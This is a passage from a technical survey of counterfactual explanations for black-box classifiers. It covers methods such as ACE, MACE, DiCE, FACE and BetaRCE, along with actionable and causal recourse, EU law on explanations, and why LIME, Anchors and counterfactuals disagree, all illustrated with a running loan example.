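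A search can also use a generative model to stay among realistic inputs. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) does this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the record from them. The method, C-CHVAE, draws lists close to the instance's own, rebuilds a record from each and queries the black-box model until the prediction changes. It measures distance between the compressed lists instead of the original inputs, so which records count as close depends on how the autoencoder learned to compress the data.

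### Using fewer queries

Thousands of queries can be slow and expensive for an outsider. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, reduce the number with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the answers so far to choose the next query. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Query the model on a few starting points, usually 30.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the answers. This is a statistical model that estimates the probability of each outcome at any point and how uncertain that estimate is.
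3. Query the point with the highest expected improvement over the best candidate so far. A good candidate is close to the instance, has an estimated probability near 0.5 and changes little else.
4. Refit the Gaussian process, increase the penalty for being far from 0.5, and repeat step 3. The penalty has the same role as λ in Wachter and colleagues' objective.
5. Use the fitted process to find points with probabilities closest to 0.5, and return the one nearest to the instance.

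The fifth step examines 8,000 points, but it needs hardly any further queries because the probabilities come from the Gaussian process.

In a two-dimensional example with crescent-shaped classes, ACE found a counterfactual after 14 queries, and Growing Spheres found one after 501. The Growing Spheres counterfactual was closer (a distance of 0.59, compared with 0.68), but it changed both features, while ACE's changed only one.

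Guerrero and Rojas then explained the predictions of random forests on eight datasets. They ran each method 100 times on each of two instances per dataset. These are the averages for the first instance in the four datasets with only numerical features:

| Data | Features | Queries, ACE | Queries, Growing Spheres | Distance, ACE | Distance, Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 4 | 54 | 6,313 | 2,036 | 1.15 |
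| Diabetes | 8 | 71 | 28,013 | 34.1 | 5.5 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 60 | 40,883 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Software defects | 21 | 56 | 139,093 | 627 | 27.7 |

Growing Spheres needed more queries as the number of features grew, while ACE always needed fewer than 100. But ACE's counterfactuals were much further from the original input on three of the four datasets. Guerrero and Rojas describe the distances from Growing Spheres as only "slightly better", although on the diabetes data they were about six times shorter.

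These distances are unscaled, so columns with large numbers dominate them. In a second test, Guerrero and Rojas used 100 new instances from each dataset and scaled the distances by the standard deviation. ACE now found closer counterfactuals than Growing Spheres on three of the four datasets, including software defects (4.05 against 9.59), but not on blood donation (1.83 against 0.65). Because both the instances and the scaling changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the reversal. BayCon, an earlier method that also uses Bayesian optimisation, found closer counterfactuals than ACE on all four datasets but needed between 1,000 and 4,000 queries on average.

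ACE gets the best overall scores partly because Guerrero and Rojas combine several measures into one score and give the number of queries the largest weight, 35%. A lender that can query its own model freely might reasonably prefer a slower search that finds closer counterfactuals.

ACE's advantage is clearer with categorical features. The methods were tested on two tic-tac-toe positions, where each square holds a cross, a nought or nothing. Growing Spheres succeeded in 11% of runs on one position and never on the other, even with about a million queries. ACE succeeded every time with an average of fewer than 70 queries, and it almost always changed a single square. MOC, a genetic search that treats closeness, sparsity and plausibility as separate goals, succeeded in 21% and 2% of runs on the two positions.

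### Proving that nothing is closer

A search that only samples the model can't rule out a closer counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues' method, MACE, can rule one out by using a solver, but it needs the model's formula and can't work from queries alone. They call it model-agnostic because it works on several types of model, including decision trees, random forests and neural networks.

MACE uses the solver to search for an input that gets the other outcome, is within a distance δ of the instance and meets any further conditions, such as an unchanged age. MACE then lowers δ if the solver finds such an input and raises it if none exists, so each call halves the range of possible distances.

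For the loan model, we measure distance as the average change in the two features, each as a share of its range. A's nearest approval is at a distance of (6/80 + 0)/2 = 0.0375. The solver finds approvals within 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 of A, then proves that there are none within 0.03125. After these five calls, we know that the nearest approval is between 0.03125 and 0.0625 from A. If only income changes, that is a raise of between 5 and 10. Five more calls narrow the gap between the two bounds to about 0.001.

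Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with three other methods, including one that picks the nearest person in the data who got the other outcome. MACE's counterfactuals were on average 70% closer on census data, 75% closer on credit data and 21% closer on COMPAS. The gain was smaller on COMPAS, probably because each person there has only five features, so the data often already contain a close match.

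Reaching this certainty can take a long time. With δ accurate to 0.001, MACE took a few seconds for most logistic regressions and up to about a minute for random forests. For a neural network with only 20 hidden neurons, it averaged more than nine hours per person on the census data under the L1 distance. The other methods took at most about 30 seconds, although some often failed to return a usable counterfactual.

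### Several counterfactuals at once

MACE finds several counterfactuals by running again with a condition that excludes its earlier answers. In one example, a logistic regression predicted that a borrower with a latest bill of $370 and a latest payment of $40 would default. MACE's alternatives included a payment of $1,448 with almost the same bill, a payment of $1,241 with no bill, and a payment of $390 with no bill and a graduate degree.

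These conditions only require each new answer to differ from the earlier ones in at least one feature. Mothilal and colleagues designed DiCE to spread the answers out more. Its main version searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together and minimises

average loss + λ₁ × average distance from the instance − λ₂ × det(K).

The loss penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired outcome. K is a table with k rows and k columns whose entries are 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and its determinant, det(K), is larger when the counterfactuals are further apart. For two counterfactuals at distance D from each other, it is

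det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + D)².

The reward is 0 if the two counterfactuals are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3. Since the reward levels off, moving them very far apart adds little to it.

DiCE also replaces the squared loss with one that is zero once the probability of approval reaches about 0.73. With a target of 1, a squared loss would keep pushing a counterfactual whose probability is already 0.8, making the suggested change larger than necessary. After the search, DiCE resets numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the counterfactual's outcome stays the same. This version uses gradients, so step-function models require one of the package's query-only searches.

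Mothilal and colleagues used DiCE to explain small neural networks on four datasets. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when ten were requested. Simpler searches returned more duplicates and failures as the number requested grew, especially on COMPAS. On Lending Club data, the numerical features of DiCE's ten counterfactuals were up to 11 times as diverse as those from the other searches. But DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the instance than theirs.

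Mothilal and colleagues also tested how well a few examples convey the nearby decision boundary. They built a nearest-neighbour classifier from only the instance and at most ten counterfactuals, which gives each new point the class of the closest of these examples. They then drew 1,000 random points within a set distance of the instance and compared the classifier's predictions with the model's.

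The rule was about as accurate as LIME's surrogate, which LIME fits to 5,000 altered copies. In most settings, the rule was also better at identifying the points that get the counterfactual outcome. Mothilal and colleagues treat the rule as a best case of how a person might generalise from the examples, but say it can't replace experiments with people.

Such a rule can go wrong in the loan example. If the known examples are A and an approval at an income of 50 and a debt of 12, the rule predicts approval for any income above 47, the halfway point, although the real threshold is 50. It also approves someone with an income of 55 and a debt of 30, because the limit on debt can't be inferred from either example. Adding more approved examples wouldn't correct this mistake, since the rule needs a refused example with too much debt.

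### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, typically a photograph with pixel changes that people can barely see. DeepFool, a standard method for finding adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example a counterfactual by a different name, and many techniques for finding adversarial examples can also find counterfactuals.

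Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in the changes people want. An attacker wants the change to go unnoticed, so many tiny pixel changes work best. A refused applicant needs to see what changed, which is easier when only one or two features do. Wachter and colleagues note that the standard work on adversarial examples doesn't use distances suited to counterfactual explanations. Karimi and colleagues also distinguish the two by their aims, since they want counterfactuals that people can act on.

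Wachter and colleagues consider it at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as for it to be close to the instance. They suggest that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, which would explain why a model can respond so differently to a picture that looks the same. In their view, counterfactuals for images won't be reliable until researchers can better describe what real images have in common. Laugel and colleagues, however, accept counterfactuals that are absurd as real cases, because they want to learn about the classifier whether or not it is right.

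In Guerrero and Rojas's digit example, ACE used 59 queries to alter a handwritten 8 until a neural network classified it as a 9. The altered image had an open lower loop and looked somewhat like a 9, so a person can see what affected the classification. If the network had classified it as a 9 while it still looked like an ordinary 8, it would have been an adversarial example.

Tabular data can produce borderline cases too. Karimi and colleagues warn that a very precise search may find that a difference of a few dollars in a bank account would reverse a decision. They attribute this to the model's decision boundary, not the search. Such an explanation may make an applicant lose trust in the lender, but the model's designer can use it to check how robust the model is.

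## When the nearest counterfactual is unrealistic, unusable or out of date

A counterfactual can be correct about the model and still be useless to the person who receives it. It may describe an applicant unlike any real one, or require a change that the person can't make. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time the person reapplies. Researchers have proposed fixes for each problem, but most fixes produce counterfactuals with larger changes or need information that an outsider doesn't have.

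### Counterfactuals with no real cases behind them

A classifier returns a prediction for every input, including inputs far from its training data. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a random forest that also, by accident, learned to approve anyone with an income of 46 to 47 and a debt of 11 to 13. No past applicant was in that range. The nearest approval for applicant A, who has an income of 44 and a debt of 12, is now at an income of 46 instead of 50. This answer is true of the model, but it comes from a quirk of training rather than anything the lender knows about borrowers.

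Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path, along which the prediction never changes, connects it to a training example that the model correctly puts in the same class. Every path out of the small pocket at 46 passes through refusals. The approval at 50 connects by such a path to any correctly classified past applicant in the main approved region.

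Nobody can query every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues use a chain of points instead. Each point must be within a small distance ε of the next, and all must get the same prediction. Their test looks for unjustified counterfactuals around an instance:

1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly puts in the other class, and draw a ball around the instance that just reaches it.
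2. Query the model on many random points in the ball and keep those that get the other class.
3. Group the points that chains connect. The group that contains the training example is justified.
4. Extend the search outwards to the next nearest training example of that class, and check whether any remaining group now connects to it. Repeat until every group has either connected or stopped growing.

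They applied the test to random forests trained on four datasets. The share of instances with at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby was 37% and 41% on two small, simple datasets, 63% on Boston house prices and 81% on data about reoffending. Replacing the random forest with a support vector classifier, which draws smoother boundaries, reduced the share on the house prices to 29%. Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because each of its two classes fills one unbroken region.

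These figures show how often a search could go wrong, so Laugel and colleagues also tested how often three search methods did, using the instances where over a quarter of the candidate points were unjustified. Growing Spheres returned a justified counterfactual in 94% of cases on the reoffending data and in 84% to 93% on the house prices, but in only 63% and 67% on the two simple datasets. A random pick from the candidates would have been justified less than 75% of the time, so the last two results may be no better than chance. LORE, adapted to return single points, did better on every dataset (70% to 100%). Laugel and colleagues think a search can favour connected points if it gives up some closeness.

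The test needs the training data, so an applicant can't run it, and they designed it for data with few features.

A justified counterfactual may still fall where there is no data. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* gives an artificial example with three clusters of points and a model whose prediction depends only on whether the second feature is above 6. For points in the lower right cluster, Growing Spheres raises the second feature and leaves the first unchanged, which puts the counterfactuals in an empty corner of the data. They still meet Laugel and colleagues' definition of justified, because a path through the empty region connects them to real examples without crossing the decision boundary.

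### Keeping to regions with data

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, require both the counterfactual and the route to it to lie where there are data. They give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant whom a lender tells to double their salary. People with that salary exist, but the applicant probably can't become one of them without first gaining skills. FACE works with the training examples themselves:

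1. Link every pair of examples that are close together, unless the step between them is impossible, such as becoming younger.
2. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by a penalty that grows as the data around its midpoint become sparser.
3. Mark as targets the examples that get the desired outcome with enough confidence and lie in a dense enough region.
4. Find the cheapest route from the instance to any target with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.

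In the FACE experiments, a route's length is multiplied by a penalty of −log(density). A direct route of length 1 with an estimated density of 0.05 scores about 3.0. A detour of length 2 through a region with a density of 0.5 scores only about 1.4, so FACE selects the detour. On images of handwritten digits, the lowest-scoring route from a 0 to an 8 passed through a series of gradually changing zeros.

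*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) compares FACE with Growing Spheres. On diabetes data, FACE's counterfactuals were closer to their nearest training examples (an average distance of 0.25, against 0.36 for Growing Spheres) but farther from the instance being explained (0.88 against 0.80). On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, FACE was better on both measures, probably because Growing Spheres overshoots when there are many features.

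However, FACE can only return a record that is already in the data, so a lender that passed on the result unaltered would reveal another customer's details. If the links don't reach any target, the user must relax the settings, which Poyiadzi and colleagues show can lead to a poor counterfactual. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a common implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of records, so its experiments ran FACE on a sample of the data. For 100,000 applicants, the full table would have 10 billion entries. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on FACE with a statistical model of how the features depend on one another, and penalizes each stretch of a path according to how improbable it is.

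C-CHVAE, which searches an autoencoder's compressed space, also keeps its counterfactuals near the data. On two credit datasets, they were outliers less often than those of the other methods tested, by up to 20 percentage points, and more of them were connected to real examples.

C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were also harder to reach. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* measures difficulty in percentile shifts, which are how far a person would have to move up or down the ranking of all applicants on a feature. In the loan example, raising A's income from 44 to 50 moves A from the 30th percentile to the 37.5th, a shift of 7.5 percentiles. On both datasets, C-CHVAE tended to require a larger maximum shift than the competing methods. A nearer counterfactual requires less change, but it may combine features in a way that no real person does.

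### Changes that a person cannot make

A counterfactual can be realistic but impossible to act on. A refused applicant of 50 cannot use the information that the model would approve a similar person of 40, although many such people exist.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features within their control. For each feature, the user of their method lists the permitted changes. Age can't change on request, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards must be whole. The method then gives a solver the following problem, for a person x and a change a:

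minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a being a permitted change.

If no permitted change leads to approval, the solver can prove it. Suppose a lender subtracts a person's debt from their income, subtracts another 60 if they have ever defaulted, and approves anyone whose result is at least 50. If incomes are capped at 100, a past defaulter can reach at most 100 − 0 − 60 = 40, so no permitted change to income or debt will get them approved. A search that only samples points couldn't prove this. The proof is available only for linear models, and it depends on the limits the user sets for each feature.

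Ustun and colleagues found a similar case in real data on 30,000 credit-card customers. They trained a series of logistic regressions with increasingly heavy penalties on the coefficients. The penalty hardly affected accuracy, but heavy penalties left some people with no recourse. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, which Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing with one for recent defaults. Heavier penalties also meant that people with recourse had to change more. The median person had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles, up from 20.

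The training data can have a much larger effect. Ustun and colleagues trained two models on another credit dataset, one on everyone and one only on people 35 and older, and set both to approve the same share of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. In a third dataset, men and women with similar predicted risk had different costs of recourse, even though the model didn't use gender.

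These results depend on a correct list of what people can change. In the second dataset, Ustun and colleagues treated everything except age and number of dependants as changeable. The changes they list for a 28-year-old under the first model include raising the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. No lender should recommend that, and the method produced it only because nobody had ruled it out.

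### Changes that cause other changes

Advice to change one feature usually assumes the others stay the same. Suppose applicant A raises their income from 44 to 50 as advised, but the better-paid job requires a car bought on credit. If each extra thousand of income adds 1.5 thousand of debt, A's debt rises from 12 to 21 and the lender refuses A again, this time for owing too much. No raise alone can get A approved, so A must also limit the debt.

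A side effect can also make the task easier. Applicant C, who earns 44 and owes 25, is 0.8 away from the nearest approval. Suppose that for every extra thousand C earns, C pays off a thousand of debt. We can work out the effect of a raise in three steps:

1. Use C's present figures to find what is particular to C. If debt = U − income, then 25 = U − 44 and U = 69.
2. Set income to its new value of 50.
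3. Recalculate debt with the same U, which gives 69 − 50 = 19.

The lender approves C after a raise of 6, at a cost of only 0.3. C doesn't need a separate plan to reduce the debt.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses these steps to search for the easiest set of actions instead of the nearest counterfactual. It proves that changing the features listed in a counterfactual generally produces that counterfactual only if those features don't influence any others. A person could deliberately hold the others fixed, but that may be difficult or impossible. The method also handles features, such as a credit score, that people can't change directly but that respond to other changes.

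In Karimi and colleagues' loan example, the applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the model approves if salary plus five times the balance is at least $225,000. The nearest counterfactual is a balance of $30,000. If people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). Karimi and colleagues calculate that the raise takes about half as much effort as saving the $5,000, because they divide each change by the feature's range. Many people would find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a $10,000 raise, so a method that uses a causal model still needs a sensible measure of effort.

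Karimi and colleagues also explained the decisions for 50 people in the German credit data. Actions taken from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than those from their causal method for a logistic regression, and 65% more for a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years, while the causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. The causal method can't do worse under its own causal model, because it searches over all actions, including the one taken from the nearest counterfactual. The size of the difference depends on that model being right, and they fitted it to the data with simple linear regressions.

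Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their method is that the true causal model is rarely known. Wachter and colleagues had already given this as a reason not to use a causal model. A lender or clinic would have to work out how measurements such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another, and then explain this to a layperson. Karimi and colleagues answer that leaving out the causal model also requires an assumption, that the features don't affect one another, and that this can give people a false guarantee.

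Wachter and colleagues have a better argument when the person wants to check the data. If A earns 51 but the lender recorded 44 by mistake, A can tell from the counterfactual "approved at an income of 50" that the error decided the outcome. Correcting the record doesn't change A's debt, so treating the features as independent is reasonable. Karimi and colleagues accept this use of counterfactuals and object only to treating them as advice.

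Other methods try to learn the causal relations from data. Duong, Li and Xu (2021), in *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models*, estimate how features depend on their causes and penalise counterfactuals that break the pattern, such as a new occupation without the education it requires. Karimi and colleagues criticise an earlier method with a similar penalty. Such a penalty discourages counterfactuals in which a person deliberately changes a feature that has causes in the causal model, so it steers the search towards features without causes, which are often age, gender or birthplace.

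### Counterfactuals that stop working after retraining

A nearest counterfactual lies just across the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can invalidate it. If A spends a year raising their income to 50 but the lender's retrained model requires 51, the lender will refuse A again. Models change when a lender adds new data, adjusts the settings or deletes records at a customer's request.

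BetaRCE, a method by Stępka and colleagues, estimates how likely a counterfactual is to remain valid after the model changes. The user specifies which changes to expect, such as retraining on a new sample of the data or with a different random seed, and these define a set of possible future models. A counterfactual is δ-robust if at least a share δ of those models give it the desired outcome.

The method can't train every possible model, so it trains k of them and counts how many agree. It then calculates a lower bound on the true share from a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. The distribution's two parameters are the number of models that agree plus 0.5 and the number that disagree plus 0.5. With 32 models and 95% confidence, the bounds are:

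| Models that agree | Lower bound on the true share |
|---|---|
| 32 of 32 | 0.94 |
| 31 of 32 | 0.88 |
| 30 of 32 | 0.84 |

If the user sets δ to 0.9, all 32 models must therefore agree. If δ is 0.8, two may disagree.

BetaRCE starts from a counterfactual that any other method has found. If that counterfactual fails the check, BetaRCE runs a Growing Spheres search around it for the nearest point that passes. Suppose the income thresholds of A's 32 possible future models are spread evenly from 48 to 52. Only half of the models approve an income of 50, so the recommendation moves to 52 when δ is 0.9. A now has to earn 8 more instead of 6, but the advice has a good chance of still holding. The lender can use the same 32 models for every applicant, but an applicant can't train them.

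Stępka and colleagues tested the method on neural networks. The table shows how far the counterfactuals were from the instance, and the percentage that still worked after retraining on resampled data. RobX, an earlier method, moves a counterfactual to where the surrounding points get the same prediction.

| Method | Distance, diabetes | Still valid, diabetes | Distance, HELOC | Still valid, HELOC |
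|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0.88 | 69% | 2.25 | 72% |
| Growing Spheres | 0.80 | 85% | 2.78 | 79% |
| BetaRCE, δ = 0.8 | 0.84 | 90% | 3.45 | 83% |
| BetaRCE, δ = 0.9 | 0.95 | 94% | 4.50 | 88% |
| RobX, wider neighbourhood | 1.43 | 95% | 3.94 | 96% |

On the diabetes data, BetaRCE with δ at 0.9 made the counterfactuals 19% more distant than those from Growing Spheres and cut the share that failed after retraining from 15% to 6%. On HELOC, it made them 62% more distant and cut failures only from 21% to 12%. That is slightly above the 10% maximum the setting is meant to ensure, and Stępka and colleagues attribute the excess to the confidence level. RobX did better than BetaRCE on both measures on HELOC, but the user must tune it for each dataset and can't ask for a particular level of robustness.

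FACE's counterfactuals were the least likely to remain valid, even though they are real records from dense regions. A plausible counterfactual is therefore not necessarily robust, and a lender that wants both properties has to check for each separately.

BetaRCE's guarantee covers only the model changes the user anticipated. When Stępka and colleagues prepared counterfactuals for one kind of change and tested them on another, the share that stayed valid sometimes fell, by up to 4 percentage points. A lender that tightens its policy in a recession could move the decision boundary much further. The lender could protect applicants more simply by promising to honour the old counterfactual for a fixed period.

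### What the law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that this did not give people a binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only once, in a recital, which has no legal force of its own. They proposed that companies voluntarily offer counterfactuals, to give people more than the law required.

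The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a broader view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law. A court in Vienna thought the customer should receive, among other things, the personal data used and the mathematical formula behind the score.

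The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can tell which of their data it used, the legal news service MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must bring the matter to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

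A complex formula alone is not enough under the judgment, because most people could not understand it. The CJEU also suggests that a company might meet the requirement by telling people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the CJEU presents it only as an option. Such an explanation concerns a decision already taken, so an accurate statement about the old model could satisfy Article 15(1)(h) even if the person can't act on it or the company has since retrained the model.

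American law requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons, but Ustun and colleagues point out that these may not include anything the applicant can change. They suggest also giving the applicant a list of changes that would lead to approval.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the decision's main elements and the system's role in it. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right.

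## Why the three methods can give different answers

The lender refused applicant A, who earns 44 and owes 12. The three methods explain the refusal as follows:

| Method | Setting | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | four bins | weights for approval: income −0.083, debt +0.417 |
| LIME | eight bins | weights for approval: income −0.357, debt +0.357 |
| Anchors | four ranges | no rule reaches a precision of 0.95 |
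| Anchors | eight ranges | "income 40–50", with a precision of 1 |
| Counterfactual search | L1 distance | an income of 50, with debt still at 12 |

The three results for A differ but are all correct, because the methods answer different questions. LIME's four-bin weights alone would suggest that A's case was mostly about debt, but the anchor doesn't include debt and the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

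LIME measures an average effect, and debt gets a large weight because it decides the outcome for the many copies with high incomes. Anchors finds conditions that were enough for the refusal, and an income between 40 and 50 is enough whatever the debt. Counterfactual search finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision. A's debt is already acceptable, so only income has to change.

Settings matter as well, since Anchors has the same aim with four ranges as with eight but finds a rule only with eight.

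### How sufficiency and change are related

If explanations are exact, the abductive and contrastive explanations of a prediction determine each other. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set that can alter the prediction if changed while all other features stay the same. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and vice versa. A minimal hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection, and would miss one of those sets if any of its members were dropped.

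Suppose another lender approves anyone who has a job and also has savings or a guarantor:

| Applicant has | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| job, savings, guarantor | approve | {job, savings}, {job, guarantor} | {job}, {savings, guarantor} |
| job only | refuse | {savings, guarantor} | {savings}, {guarantor} |
| none of them | refuse | {job}, {savings, guarantor} | {job, savings}, {job, guarantor} |

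In the first row, {job} and {savings, guarantor} are the only minimal sets that share a member with each of the two abductive explanations.

If a set of fixed features shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, every feature in that explanation is free to change, so the fixed set can't guarantee the prediction. If the fixed set includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the remaining features don't contain a complete one, so changing them can't alter the prediction.

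In the original loan model, B's approval has one abductive explanation, {income, debt}, and two contrastive ones, {income} and {debt}. Applicant C earns too little and owes too much. C's refusal has two abductive explanations, {income} and {debt}, because either problem is enough for the refusal, and one contrastive explanation, {income, debt}, because C must fix both to be approved.

A feature that can change the prediction by itself therefore belongs to every abductive explanation. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call such a feature necessary, and a single solver check can identify it. It also follows that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). To find out whether gender could play any part in a decision,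 a lender therefore needs to examine only one of the two kinds of explanation.

Even exact explanations of the same kind can differ. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation for the predictions of boosted trees on six datasets. On German credit data, predictions had an average of 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations. Two methods could therefore each return a provably correct explanation of the same prediction but name different features.

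### Why the relation fails for LIME, Anchors and nearest counterfactuals

The relation holds only if the explanations are sets of features, the guarantee has no exceptions, and both kinds of explanation use the same input space. LIME returns weights instead of sets, and a feature can have a large average effect without being sufficient or necessary.

Anchors returns a set of conditions but allows exceptions. The rule "income 50–60" passed as an anchor for B's approval when most past applicants owed little, but it shares no feature with the contrastive explanation {debt}. Anchors also fixes ranges instead of exact values. Finally, the proof requires that a sufficient set stay sufficient when more features are fixed, and anchors lack this property.

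A nearest counterfactual is one point, and the features it changes may not form a minimal set. Under the squared Euclidean distance, for example, it may change both income and debt even if changing income alone would have been enough. The relation also holds only when a change to any other class is acceptable, so it fails if there are more than two classes and the person wants a particular one.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how far ordinary counterfactuals are from minimal on 21 datasets. For boosted trees, contrastive explanations contained 2.0 features on average. Counterfactuals from DiCE changed an average of 2.3 features, those from Growing Spheres 3.5, and those from Wachter and colleagues' method 20.6. In Wachter and colleagues' own diabetes examples, only one or two features changed. The averages count changes of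 any size equally, so tiny leftover adjustments would raise them.

The same paper proposes an explanation that combines change and sufficiency. It lists the features to change and those that must stay the same, and it guarantees the new outcome whatever happens to the rest. For A, it would be "raise income to 50 and keep debt at 12". This shows why debt matters to A even though it doesn't need to change. However, the guarantee requires the model's formula, and the list of features to keep can be long. On datasets averaging 27 features, the list averaged 8 features for boosted trees and 21 for small neural networks.

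### How often attribution methods disagree

LIME can also disagree with methods that return the same kind of answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost all thought the sizes of the weights could not be compared between methods.

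Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. Four compare the top k features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position in both.
- Sign agreement requires it to have the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

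Suppose one explanation ranks debt, income and age highest, and another ranks income, debt and postcode highest. If they agree on the sign of debt but not of income, feature agreement is 2/3 and sign agreement is 1/3. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both zero because no feature has the same rank in both lists. The remaining two measures compare the order of any features the user selects, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of pairs in the same order.

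"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where rank agreement over the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but both scored the same predefined patches of each image. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

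Random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the explanations to stabilize or far more than earlier work recommended. The study didn't include Anchors or counterfactual search.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third whether the explanation matched the person's intuition. Of the responses about everyday work, 86% described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements, but these responses came from only 14 people, two of whom proposed measuring fidelity.

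### Different neighbourhoods, different approximations

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) trace the disagreement to what each method approximates. They show that eight attribution methods fit a linear model to the black box near the instance, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. The eight include LIME, Kernel SHAP and the four gradient methods from Krishna and colleagues' study, but not Anchors or counterfactual search. Their version of LIME sets missing features to zero, whereas LIME's default for tables uses bins.

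Their no-free-lunch theorem implies that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any model of the same simple kind could achieve over the whole input space. In the "not bad" example, d is 0.275, and Kernel SHAP's surrogate, which is exact on two of the four copies, has a larger error than that on the other two. If the black box is itself a weighted sum, d is zero, so the theorem sets no positive lower bound on the error.

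Methods can disagree even then. For example, the lender's score is 0.01 × income in thousands, and applicant B earns 56 thousand. A gradient gives income a weight of 0.01, the effect of one more thousand. Han and colleagues' version of LIME gives 0.56, the effect of having B's income instead of none. LIME's default with four bins gives −0.133, because B's bin has a lower average score than the others. All three numbers are correct, but only the gradient measures the effect of a small raise.

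Han and colleagues recommend methods that can recover the black box when it belongs to the same simple class as the surrogate. For continuous data, this favours gradients, or a version of LIME that adds small random noise to the values. For yes-or-no features, it favours LIME and Kernel SHAP. In their experiments, the best method also depended on the type of test. LIME and Kernel SHAP were among the best at identifying unimportant features when the test replaced feature values with zero, and two gradient methods were best when it added noise.

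### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

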